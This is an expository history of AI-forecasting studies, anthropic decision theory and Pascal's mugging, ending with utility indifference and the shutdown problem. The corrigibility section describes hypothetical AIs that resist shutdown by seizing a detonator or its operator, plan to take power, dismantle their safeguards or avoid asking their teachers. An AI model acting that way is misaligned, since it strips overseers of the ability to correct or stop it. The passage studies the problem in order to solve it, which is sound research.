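The value of such plans depends on when human-level AI will arrive. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute examined how far predictions of that date could be trusted. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* concluded that experts disagreed widely and that their predictions were no different from those of non-experts. Experts did disagree widely, but the comparison with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column, an error nobody pointed out in print until 2016.

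### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. The study's statistics cover only the 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

The 95 predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster thought AI was 50 per cent likely, or the median date from a group of experts. Some people had predicted only a machine somewhat below or far above human level. He left their dates unchanged because the two kinds of prediction were about equally common.

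This procedure can create differences that the speakers did not intend. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but taking the midpoint of the second person's range puts their predictions 50 years apart. Armstrong and Sotala published their spreadsheet and encouraged readers to make their own estimates.

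They expected the predictions to be poor before they looked at the data. The psychologist James Shanteau had found that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts and, above all, when they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody had built a human-level AI, so the people predicting one had received no feedback.

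Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from "insight", as was common at FHI. Grind is work that will succeed if enough people do it for long enough, such as making a blockbuster film, and past projects show roughly how long it takes. Insight, such as that needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is much harder to predict. People who forecast AI from the growth of computing power had predicted the grind but left out whatever insight the software needed.

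### What the dates showed

Experts' predictions often differed by 50 years, and seven of the 95 dates fell after 2100. Most of the predictions must therefore be wrong, though a few people might still have known better than the rest. Some of the spread may come from different definitions of AI. Armstrong (2012) said in *How We're Predicting AI*, his talk at that October's Singularity Summit, that he had not sorted the predictions by definition because he had too few of them.

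There was little evidence for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. The theory also implies that old people would expect AI much sooner than young people, but AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a person's age and the number of years they expected to wait.

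The predictions fit better with another theory, that people always put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to make the work seem important and far enough off that nobody can soon prove them wrong. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. These came from 21 of the 62 experts (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 non-experts (39 per cent). The graphs for the two groups looked almost identical, and Armstrong and Sotala suspected that both groups were guessing in the same way.

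Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these also resembled the rest. The resemblance is weak evidence that the newer predictions will fail too. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 22 years away, so the failed predictions were bound to include few with distant dates.

Armstrong advised the Summit audience to be much less certain about when AI would arrive. When one of them asked whether this meant expecting it later, Armstrong replied that it meant both later and sooner, since somebody might have the crucial insight tomorrow. He gave his own 80 per cent range as 5 to 100 years.

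### The misread column

Katja Grace found the mistake while using the spreadsheet for other work at AI Impacts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) pointed out that the public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The spreadsheet recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and one of the methods was "expert authority". That label apparently covered both experts who relied on intuition without giving further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. It applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers the 2012 paper gave for "experts" and "non-experts".

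The supposed non-experts therefore included AI researchers who had given an argument or a model, such as Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both worked on AGI. The journalist Brad Darrach, however, counted as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. Grace noted that agreement between experts and non-experts is less surprising "when they are literally the same people", though these five made up only a little over 10 per cent of the data.

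Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) explained that he had coded the data in one way and that the codes' meaning was then misunderstood. The mistake thus happened when his work passed to Armstrong. Sotala added that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had made the data public.

The error invalidates the comparison of experts with non-experts, including the figures of 34 and 39 per cent. It does not affect the wide spread of dates, the test of the life-expectancy theory or the overall share of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead, because none of these depends on who was an expert.

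AI Impacts had meanwhile cleaned the data. It removed duplicates, large surveys that the spreadsheet counted as single predictions, and most repeat predictions by the same person, and it added some that were missing. This left 65 predictions. It also sorted people by their field, and Armstrong used the new groups to redo his count of how far ahead they expected AI:

| Group | People since 2000 | Median year since 2000 | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
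|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

(Armstrong's percentages evidently include predictions from before 2000 as well, since 47 per cent is not a possible share of six people.)

The groups do differ, although six people are too few to say much about the last two. The differences don't show that the AI researchers were more accurate. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests that such gaps could arise because some groups know more, or because people choose a field they are already optimistic about. The second explanation could easily apply to AGI researchers, who had committed their careers to building AGI. Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away.

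People who make public predictions are also unrepresentative of their field. AI Impacts compared the statements with surveys of similar people and found that the dates in the surveys were roughly a decade later. People with exciting opinions are more likely to publish them, so a collection of public statements will make a field look more optimistic than it is.

### The 2014 sequel

Armstrong and Sotala wrote a longer paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of FHI for the journal volume from the 2012 Oxford conference. Sotala contributed while he was a researcher at MIRI, according to its announcement, *New Paper*. The paper, published two years before Grace found the mistake, repeated the claim that experts predicted no differently from non-experts.

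Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used a scheme from the earlier paper that divides predictions into four types:

- **Timelines** give a date, such as the claim that a computer will pass for human in conversation by 2029.
- **Scenarios** say what will follow if something else happens. For example, cheap and easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment.
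- **Plans** say that a method will work if somebody tries it, such as building an AI by scanning a brain.
- **Issues and metastatements** concern problems with AI or the field as a whole. Steve Omohundro's claim that most AIs would seek resources is one.

The scheme also sorts predictions by method: causal models, trends whose causes are unknown, comparison with similar cases, philosophical argument, and the judgement of experts or non-experts. A trend alone has no explicit assumptions to check, as a causal model does, so Armstrong and his colleagues proposed imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's Law passed this test fairly well, because no single invention or company seemed essential to it. Robin Hanson's series of economic growth jumps did worse. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, for instance, industrialisation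 might have happened at another time, which would change the pattern he used to predict the next jump.

They applied these methods to five famous predictions, including those in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They split his forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. In 531 judgements, the volunteers called 27 per cent of the statements true, 15 per cent weakly true, 14 per cent weakly false and 32 per cent false, and could not classify the rest.

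One volunteer judged all 172 statements and so supplied almost a third of the results, but averaging the volunteers' separate scores made little difference. Armstrong and his colleagues considered a score of 42 per cent impressive for forecasts that were often quite specific, though exactly how impressive is impossible to say because it is hard to judge in hindsight how obvious a prediction was. Kurzweil's own reviews had credited him with 102 correct out of 108, or 127 out of 147. He seemed to learn little from his mistakes, so Armstrong and his colleagues trusted his trends in computing more than his judgement.

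They also tested an argument of Omohundro's that both institutes relied on. His paper convinced them that an AI of ordinary design *could* come to seek power and resources. They thought the stronger claim, that it very probably would, needed further assumptions, such as that its goals would be simpler than human morality.

Their methods would not always have picked the right expert. The scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, had built computers and broken the problem into parts. By any reasonable standard of the time, people should have believed them over the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI. Yet the scientists expected significant progress in one summer, and it was Dreyfus who, in 1965, correctly predicted many of the field's difficulties.

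### Expert forecasts up to 2026

The typical survey answer has moved little. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* found that surveys of that period usually pointed to dates between 2040 and 2050, as FHI's 2011 conference poll did. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of this 69-year gap must come from the wording.

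The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2039. Superforecasters, who have an excellent forecasting record on other kinds of question, expected it in 2047.

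The median expert's date of 2050 was 39 years away when FHI held its poll and is 24 years away now, which is within the suspicious range of 16 to 25 years. But a distant date will eventually fall within that range even if the expert never changes the prediction, so a prediction in it need not be a lazy guess.

Forecasters now get some of the feedback that was missing in 2012. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In an earlier round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts expected AI to score 33 per cent on a hard programming test by 2030, and a model did so soon after they answered. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters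 predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast mostly accurate on tests related to AI research.

These results also allow a better comparison of experts with other people. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI experts underestimated that progress, but superforecasters and the public underestimated it more. Expertise therefore seems to help people forecast the next year or two, but this doesn't show that it helps them predict a date decades away.

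Recent progress in AI agents complicates the distinction between grind and insight. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in late 2025 many people thought agents needed a major new idea, such as a way to keep learning after training. Within two months agents had become far more useful, and the best explanation he knew of was more data, more computing power and more use of an existing training method. Armstrong and Sotala had warned against assuming that no insight was needed, but people can also wrongly assume that one is.

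Their preference for explicit models over bare judgement does not depend on the faulty comparison. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses such models. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters estimated that AI already made coding twice as fast, and that AI able to replace a company's programmers would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He expected the gain above normal speed to double every five months. That gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4¼ doublings, or 21 months. A critic can dispute the five-month figure directly, and if each doubling took ten months, the wait would be 42 months.

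Such a forecast can change quickly when its inputs do. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised theirs in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) because METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. One of them had previously given a 50 per cent chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work down.

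## How did decision theory from LessWrong enter Oxford's work on anthropic reasoning?

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had left open which rule of anthropic reasoning is correct. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong proposed avoiding the question by working out what people should do and leaving aside what they should believe. He took the method largely from LessWrong, where Wei Dai, a programmer who had worked in cryptography, had published a new decision theory in 2009. Many of the puzzles Armstrong applied the method to came from Bostrom.

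### The Sleeping Beauty problem

The philosopher Adam Elga brought the Sleeping Beauty problem to wide attention in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her the day, and put her back to sleep that evening. If the coin landed heads, they don't wake her again during the experiment. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

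Halfers answer 1/2. They argue that Beauty knew on Sunday she would wake at least once, so waking gives her no new information about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3. They argue that Beauty cannot tell whether she is waking on Monday after heads, on Monday after tails or on Tuesday after tails, and if these are equally likely, the probability of heads is 1/3. In effect, halfers use the self-sampling assumption and thirders use the self-indication assumption, the two rules that Shulman and Bostrom had compared.

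Both answers can cause problems. Suppose Beauty is a halfer and the researchers tell her that it is Monday. She already gave Monday a probability of 3/4, because it is certain after heads and has an even chance after tails. Her confidence in heads therefore rises from 1/2 to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3. But the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and it is strange to be two-thirds sure that a fair coin will land heads before it is tossed.

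Bostrom's case of the presumptuous philosopher is an objection to the thirder position. In it, physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who reasons as thirders do tells them the test is unnecessary and offers to bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one.

Armstrong (2011) pointed out in *Anthropic decision theory* that repeating the experiment does not settle the matter. In 1,000 runs, Beauty will wake about 500 times after heads and 1,000 times after tails. If she always guesses tails, she will be right two-thirds of the times she wakes, but in only half of the runs.

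### Updateless decision theory

Dai had doubted the value of anthropic probabilities since before LessWrong or FHI existed. *No need for anthropic reasoning* (Dai 2001), a message to a mailing list he had founded, starts from the difficulty of choosing the reference class that the self-sampling assumption requires. Dai suggested that someone facing a bet on a coin need not ask how likely heads is. Worlds with heads and worlds with tails both contain instances of the person, who cannot tell which kind of world they are in. The person can instead ask what would happen if all these instances made the same choice.

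Dai developed this into a design for an AI in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he posted on LessWrong on 13 August 2009. The design later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). It was meant to solve problems such as counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, if the coin lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the money.

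Anyone who updates on what they have just learnt will see only a loss of $100. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth:

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

A policy of refusing was worth nothing. The LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of the two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory, would refuse when asked, even though beforehand they would have seen the value of agreeing.

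Dai imagined an AI that knows its own source code and treats possible worlds as programs, some of which run that code. The AI works out what each output it could give would lead to in all of these programs, including those its observations seem to rule out, and chooses the output with the highest expected utility. In the mugging, the AI pays after the coin lands heads because it still counts the tails world, where Omega's prediction depends on what the AI does in the heads world.

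Such an AI can still learn from evidence. Dai gave the example of an AI that has to predict each draw from an urn with five red and five white balls. The best policy starts by giving red a probability of 1/2 and lowers it to 4/9 after one red ball, as ordinary updating would. The two methods disagree only when a choice in one situation affects what happens in another, for example through a predictor or a copy.

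The first version had a flaw, which Dai corrected in February 2010. It chose the best output for each input separately. Suppose two copies of an agent see the numbers 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one picks A and the other B. Each might pick A. The revised agent chooses a complete plan for all inputs at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the value of a plan *f* as:

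EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*)

Here *E* is a possible history of the world, *U*(*E*) is its utility, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability the agent assigns to that history if it follows the plan. Most of the difficulty is in computing *M*, because the agent has to work out what would follow if its own program gave an output that it may not actually give. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" module that could do this, and called the underlying problem open.

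### What is the coupon worth?

In Armstrong's setup, Beauty can buy a coupon each time she wakes. The coupon pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and Armstrong asks for the highest price, *x*, that she should pay for it.

Suppose she will give all her winnings to a cause. After tails she buys two coupons and gains 2(1 − *x*). After heads she buys one and loses *x*. Her expected gain is:

½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − 3*x*/2

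This is positive for any price below two-thirds of a pound, so she should pay up to 67p. On Sunday she would want her later self to follow this policy, and Armstrong assumed that a consistent agent would do so.

He worked the other case with a variant of Bostrom's in which a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails. Suppose these people care about average welfare. After tails each of them gains 1 − *x*, so the average gain is also 1 − *x*, and the expected value is:

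½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*

They should pay no more than 50p. They bet like halfers and the first Beauty bets like a thirder, but both calculations give the coin an ordinary probability of 1/2. The prices differ because the agents want different things:

| What the agent cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| A cause that receives all the money | 67p |
| Everyone's total welfare | 67p |
| Everyone's average welfare | 50p |
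| Only itself, and not its copies | 50p |

The price Beauty should pay also depends on whether her gains add up. If she receives textbooks that she must read at once, the drug will erase whatever she learns on Monday. Tails then no longer doubles her gain, so she should pay only 50p, even if she wants the knowledge for her cause.

Under anthropic decision theory (ADT), the general rule behind these results, an agent finds all the decisions that must match its own and acts as if it controlled them all, using the ordinary probabilities of the different worlds. Armstrong argued that the price Beauty pays does not show what she believes. A thirder who counts only her own purchase will pay 67p, and so will a halfer who counts both purchases after tails. A thirder who also counts both would pay 80p and lose an average of 20p per experiment.

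The agents need not be identical. Armstrong supposed that one of the two people in the tails world dislikes trading, so that buying loses that person an extra 5p. At 60p, if both assume they will decide alike, they expect gains of 10p and 5p, so both buy and the assumption is correct. At 66p, the same assumption leads them to expect a gain of 1p and a loss of 4p, so one would buy and the other would not, which contradicts the assumption.

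Anthropic decision theory (ADT) makes the presumptuous philosopher less odd. If he is selfish, he should bet on the larger universe only at even odds, because he does not care what his copies win. If he cares about total welfare, he should bet on it at enormous odds, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion copies of him will win the same bet.

Armstrong gave a similar answer to the Doomsday argument, which uses the self-sampling assumption to infer that humanity will probably die out soon. Suppose humanity is equally likely to survive, with 1,000 billion people living in total, or to die out after 100 billion. Someone who values average welfare should prefer a £1 coupon on an unrelated coin toss to a £1 coupon on survival. By Armstrong's formula, the coin-toss coupon is worth 5.5 times as much, because £1 raises the average more when there are fewer people. This choice comes entirely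 from valuing average welfare, although it looks like a fear of extinction.

### What each side took from the other

Armstrong acknowledged his debt to LessWrong. In the 2011 paper he thanked Dai and Yudkowsky, along with Bostrom, Shulman, Anders Sandberg, Katja Grace and Toby Ord. That November he presented the argument on LessWrong in a series of daily posts, including *Anthropic Decision Theory III* (2011). When FHI issued the paper as a technical report in 2017, he wrote in *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"* that it was "based on posts here on Less Wrong". In the report, also titled *Anthropic decision theory*, he called ADT "nothing but the Anthropic version" of UDT and of a related theory from MIRI.

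Armstrong's own contribution was to reach an answer like Dai's from assumptions that people who study anthropic reasoning might already accept, and to show how much depends on whether agents are selfish and on how they add up welfare. Dai suggested that Armstrong cite the 2001 message, but the references in the later version include nothing by Dai, so readers who rely on them could easily miss his role.

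LessWrong writers had meanwhile taken much of their vocabulary from Bostrom. His 2001 and 2002 work on observer selection supplied the names of the two assumptions, as well as the thought experiments about the machine that creates observers and the presumptuous philosopher. LessWrong writers continued to use these terms even when they wanted to avoid anthropic probabilities. The partnership between the institutes had little to do with this borrowing, since Bostrom published the work before FHI opened. It contributed more to Armstrong's paper, because he could discuss drafts with both groups.

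Despite its Oxford affiliation, the paper did not get into a journal. In a 2017 discussion, *The doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong listed seven philosophy journals that had rejected it, including *Mind*, *Synthese* and the *Journal of Philosophy*. Some reviewers thought it unimportant, and others were committed to asking about probabilities. He had hoped to use ADT "to lure people to UDT". UDT itself had no standard academic write-up, partly because Dai was reluctant to publish one.

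### Objections to choosing without updating

The reviewers had a point, because Sleeping Beauty is a question about belief and Armstrong answered a different question. Jacques Mallah, a physicist on Dai's mailing list, had objected in 2001 that people use decision theory to get what they want and anthropic reasoning to find something out. Dai replied that without a decision theory nothing constrains how people reason, so they might as well believe anything that does not affect their actions. That is a good answer for someone placing a bet, but it will not satisfy a cosmologist who just wants to know how large the universe is.

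Others have used decisions to argue for one of the original answers. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, showed in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) that when the payoffs from each awakening simply add up, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises her expected total, while a halfer sometimes does not. Armstrong could accept this result, since adding up the payoffs leads to a price of 67p. The result favours thirding as a belief only if maximising the expected total is the right test of a belief.

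Some halfers have tried to avoid bad bets by using evidential decision theory, in which agents treat their own choices as evidence about what they do on other occasions. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), Conitzer constructed a series of bets that such agents would accept one at a time, even though accepting them all guarantees a loss. An agent who judged the whole series in advance would refuse it, which is an argument for choosing policies as Dai proposed.

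Selfish agents are a harder case. Suppose the machine puts the first person it creates in Room 1 and, after tails, a second person in Room 2. By Armstrong's reasoning, someone who does not know her room should pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 on *heads*. The ticket is worthless in Room 2, so it must be worth more than 50p in Room 1 to justify that price. But exactly one person is in Room 1 however the coin lands, so by the same reasoning someone who knows she is there should also pay only 50p. A trader who dealt with her before and after she learnt her room could ensure that she sometimes lost and never gained.

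Dai raised this objection when Armstrong posted the paper. In a later version Armstrong attributed halfer-like betting only to average utilitarians and to agents he called "psychologically selfish". Dai had no solution either, and acknowledged in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that his theory simply assumes agents have no selfish values of this kind, although people seem to have them. He was no longer sure that it was right to treat disagreements about anthropic reasoning as differences of preference, or where those preferences should come from.

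Many philosophers reject the updateless approach itself. In the mugging, you *know* that the coin landed heads and that paying will gain you nothing. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a similar case from MIRI's related theory. A predictor puts $1,000 in one transparent box, and puts a million dollars in a second only if it expects you to leave the $1,000. Most people who take a single box become rich. But whatever you see in the boxes, taking both gets you $1,000 more, and Schwarz considers that the rational choice even though the predictor rewards people for choosing otherwise.

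*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise by defending payment to Omega as cooperation with your past self. Your earlier self would have wanted you to pay, and people who honour such plans do better on average. This makes the choice easier to accept, but a critic can still ask why you should honour a commitment you never made.

Philosophers have also continued to work on the probabilities. Carlsmith's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority* (2022), treats anthropic reasoning as one of three topics that could upset the usual case for how to do the most good. In *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures*, Schwarz argues that our not being lizards is no reason to reject a theory on which a distant planet has many lizards, as it would be if we regarded ourselves as randomly chosen observers. The two approaches may be compatible.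 The LessWrong post *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* describes a repeated game without memory loss in which an updateless agent who starts out undecided between the two assumptions comes to act on whichever fits its memories better.

### Pascal's mugging

Another idea reached Oxford more directly, through Overcoming Bias, the blog that FHI supported. Yudkowsky posted *Pascal's Mugging* there in October 2007. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people if he does not get it. He is almost certainly lying. But a few extra symbols can describe a vastly larger number, so the size of the threat can grow much faster than its probability falls. Someone who maximises expected utility then seems obliged to pay. Yudkowsky had discussed a variant with three friends in 2006 without finding an answer, so he invited "any analytic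 philosophers who might happen to read Overcoming Bias" to try.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a three-page dialogue for the philosophy journal *Analysis*. His Pascal values every happy day of life equally, with no upper limit, and his wallet is worth one such day. He gives the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion of having magic powers and keeping his word. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

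10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days

In Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal hands his wallet to a mugger who promises him a huge but finite reward. Because the reward is finite, Pascal cannot blame the paradoxes of infinity, as critics of the original Pascal's wager do. In a footnote, Bostrom credited Yudkowsky with naming the problem and said that various people had been discussing similar cases informally. He also thanked two FHI colleagues, Toby Ord and Rebecca Roache.

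Bostrom had changed Yudkowsky's threat into an offer of a reward. The LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that someone can defeat the threat by resolving in advance to ignore all blackmail, but this does not help against an offer of a reward.

Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky with an anthropic argument. Very few people can decide the fate of a huge population, so the probability that you are one of them should fall as the population grows. According to Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this "leverage penalty" could lead people to dismiss such claims even when the evidence made them worth taking seriously. The penalty also does not obviously apply to Bostrom's version, in which all the happy days could go to Pascal.

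Russell (2022) continued the dialogue in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, asking whether Pascal could protect himself by allowing for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. The average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger offers what Pascal will think, at the time, is a 50 per cent profit. If he guesses the higher chance, the offer is worth only 0.75 of a day. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise far more, so the offer is worth over 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest.

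Russell's characters apply the lesson to donors who must choose between nets that prevent fevers and "magical machines" that might help far more people. If the donors are as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low, their guesses will be too high on average. They should usually lower their estimates for such long shots, but no finite reduction will rule out every offer.

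## How did utility indifference become part of the research on corrigibility?

Stuart Armstrong took much of his decision theory from LessWrong, but researchers in Berkeley got utility indifference, his method for making an AI accept shutdown, from Oxford. FHI published the method in 2010, and in 2014 it became the starting point for a joint paper with MIRI on corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down.

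As Bostrom and Omohundro had argued, an AI with a fixed goal has reason to stop people from changing the goal or switching the AI off, even if it understands that its makers chose the wrong goal. A programmer can easily add a shutdown routine to a simple system, but an AI that can rewrite its own code has reason to delete the routine.

### Making an AI indifferent to an explosion

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it was turning against people. An intelligent AI would foresee this and try to take control of the detonator or the person first. Some people had suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the detonator. Armstrong instead changed what the AI values. He explained in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) that he disliked the other idea because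 false beliefs could have unpredictable effects on a superintelligent machine.

In his design, pressing the button sends a signal along a wire. Somewhere on the wire a random event *X*, such as a quantum measurement, either lets the signal through (*X* = 1) or blocks it (*X* = 0). The designers can make a block extremely unlikely. They then replace the AI's utility function *u* with a new one, *v*:

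*v*(*ω*) = *u*(*ω*) − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀) if *X* = 1

*v*(*ω*) = *u*(*ω*) otherwise

The symbols have these meanings:

- *ω* is a possible world, including its whole history.
- *E* is the set of worlds that share the history of *ω* up to the moment of *X*.
- *E*₁ and *E*₀ are the worlds in *E* where the signal gets through and where it does not.
- *U*(*E*₁) and *U*(*E*₀) are the average utilities of those worlds under *u*, weighted by their probabilities.

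Suppose the AI expects a utility of 100 if the wire blocks the signal. If the signal gets through, the explosion is equally likely to spare the AI's factory, for a utility of 20, or destroy it, for a utility of 0. *U*(*E*₁) is therefore 10 and *U*(*E*₀) is 100, so the formula adds 90 to the utility of both explosion outcomes, raising them to 110 and 90, which average 100. The AI now expects the same utility whether or not the signal gets through, but it still prefers an explosion that spares the factory.

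Armstrong's LessWrong post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* shows how indifference could change an AI's plans. An AI has decided to seize power, but a person can press a button that signals explosives to destroy it. Its plan has a 2 per cent risk of failure if it also takes control of that person, and a 1 per cent risk if it leaves them alone. Suppose success is worth 100, failure or destruction is worth 0, and the signal gets through 99 per cent of the time. An ordinary AI expects 98 if it controls the person and about 1 if it does not. An indifferent AI values an explosion as highly as a blocked signal, so it expects 99 from leaving the person alone. It therefore ignores the button, and the explosives almost certainly stop it.

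Nick Bostrom found a flaw in Armstrong's first version, which compared all the worlds where *X* = 1 with all those where *X* = 0. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds. The two with a blocked signal are worth 2 and 0, and the two with an explosion are both worth 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so Armstrong's first formula added 1 to each explosion. If the AI then learnt something that ruled out one world of each kind, it could be left with a blocked signal worth 2 and an explosion worth 1, and it would no longer be indifferent to the button. Armstrong fixed this by comparing only worlds that the AI cannot tell apart before *X*, as the published formula does.

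Readers of the post made the more basic objection that programmers could correct the AI's utility function if they knew it, and couldn't add a term to it if they didn't. Armstrong replied that having access to a function is different from knowing whether its results would be good. His formula needs only access. This reply is fair for an AI with an explicit utility function, but it doesn't help with one whose goals are spread through millions of learnt connections.

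Indifference also has a drawback. The AI behaves as if the explosives could never go off, so they no longer deter it, and it might dismantle them if it needed the materials. In the comments on *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, a LessWrong user's post sharing the report, Armstrong suggested adding a second set of explosives to which the AI was not indifferent.

A commenter there thought the hard part would be getting the AI to build the same weakness into its successors. Armstrong replied, "why would it want its siblings to care about something it doesn't?" He had been more cautious in the report, where he warned that a self-improving AI might undermine its own indifference. The question of successors later became one of the main objections to the method.

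### Paying an AI to change its values

Armstrong next extended the method from shutdown to any change of goals. In *Proper value learning through indifference*, which he had posted on LessWrong by June 2014, he compared the AI to a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. The donor loses nothing by switching to Oxfam if somebody else gives the malaria charity £9 a day in return. Programmers could likewise compensate an AI for a change of values by adding directly to its utility.

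When the AI's utility function changes from *u* to *v*, its overall utility becomes:

*v* − E(*v* | the change happens) + E(*u* | the change fails)

Here E is the expected value. Suppose the AI expects 80 by its old standard if the change fails, and 30 by its new standard if it succeeds. The formula adds 50 to the new utility, so the AI expects 80 either way and has no reason to resist the change or hurry it along. The AI would accept changes only through a channel its programmers had approved, so it could still resist a saboteur who used another route.

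Armstrong wanted to prevent an AI from manipulating the people who teach it. In a problem he called "Cake or Death", an AI assigns a 50% probability to each of two possibilities: that baking cakes is right, or that killing people is. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it predicts that its programmers would answer "cake", asking them leads to one cake, with a value of 1. Causing three deaths without asking has a 50% chance of being right, for an expected value of 1.5, so the AI avoids asking.

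The history of the name shows how thoroughly the two institutes' discussions had mixed. Under the 2014 post, one commenter was fairly sure they had invented it at a recent MIRI workshop. Another replied that it came from an old FHI discussion, and the first conceded that it had been in use since at least 2012. Both had borrowed it from a routine by the comedian Eddie Izzard. In the 2015 paper on values, Armstrong thanked Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Daniel Dewey from FHI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares from MIRI, and several others who had worked with both institutes.

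### The shutdown problem

Robert Miles, later known for his videos on AI safety, suggested the word "corrigible" in May 2014 in a comment on a Facebook post by Yudkowsky. Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote the joint paper with Armstrong of FHI. MIRI released it on 18 October 2014, and it was presented at a workshop on AI and ethics in Texas the following January.

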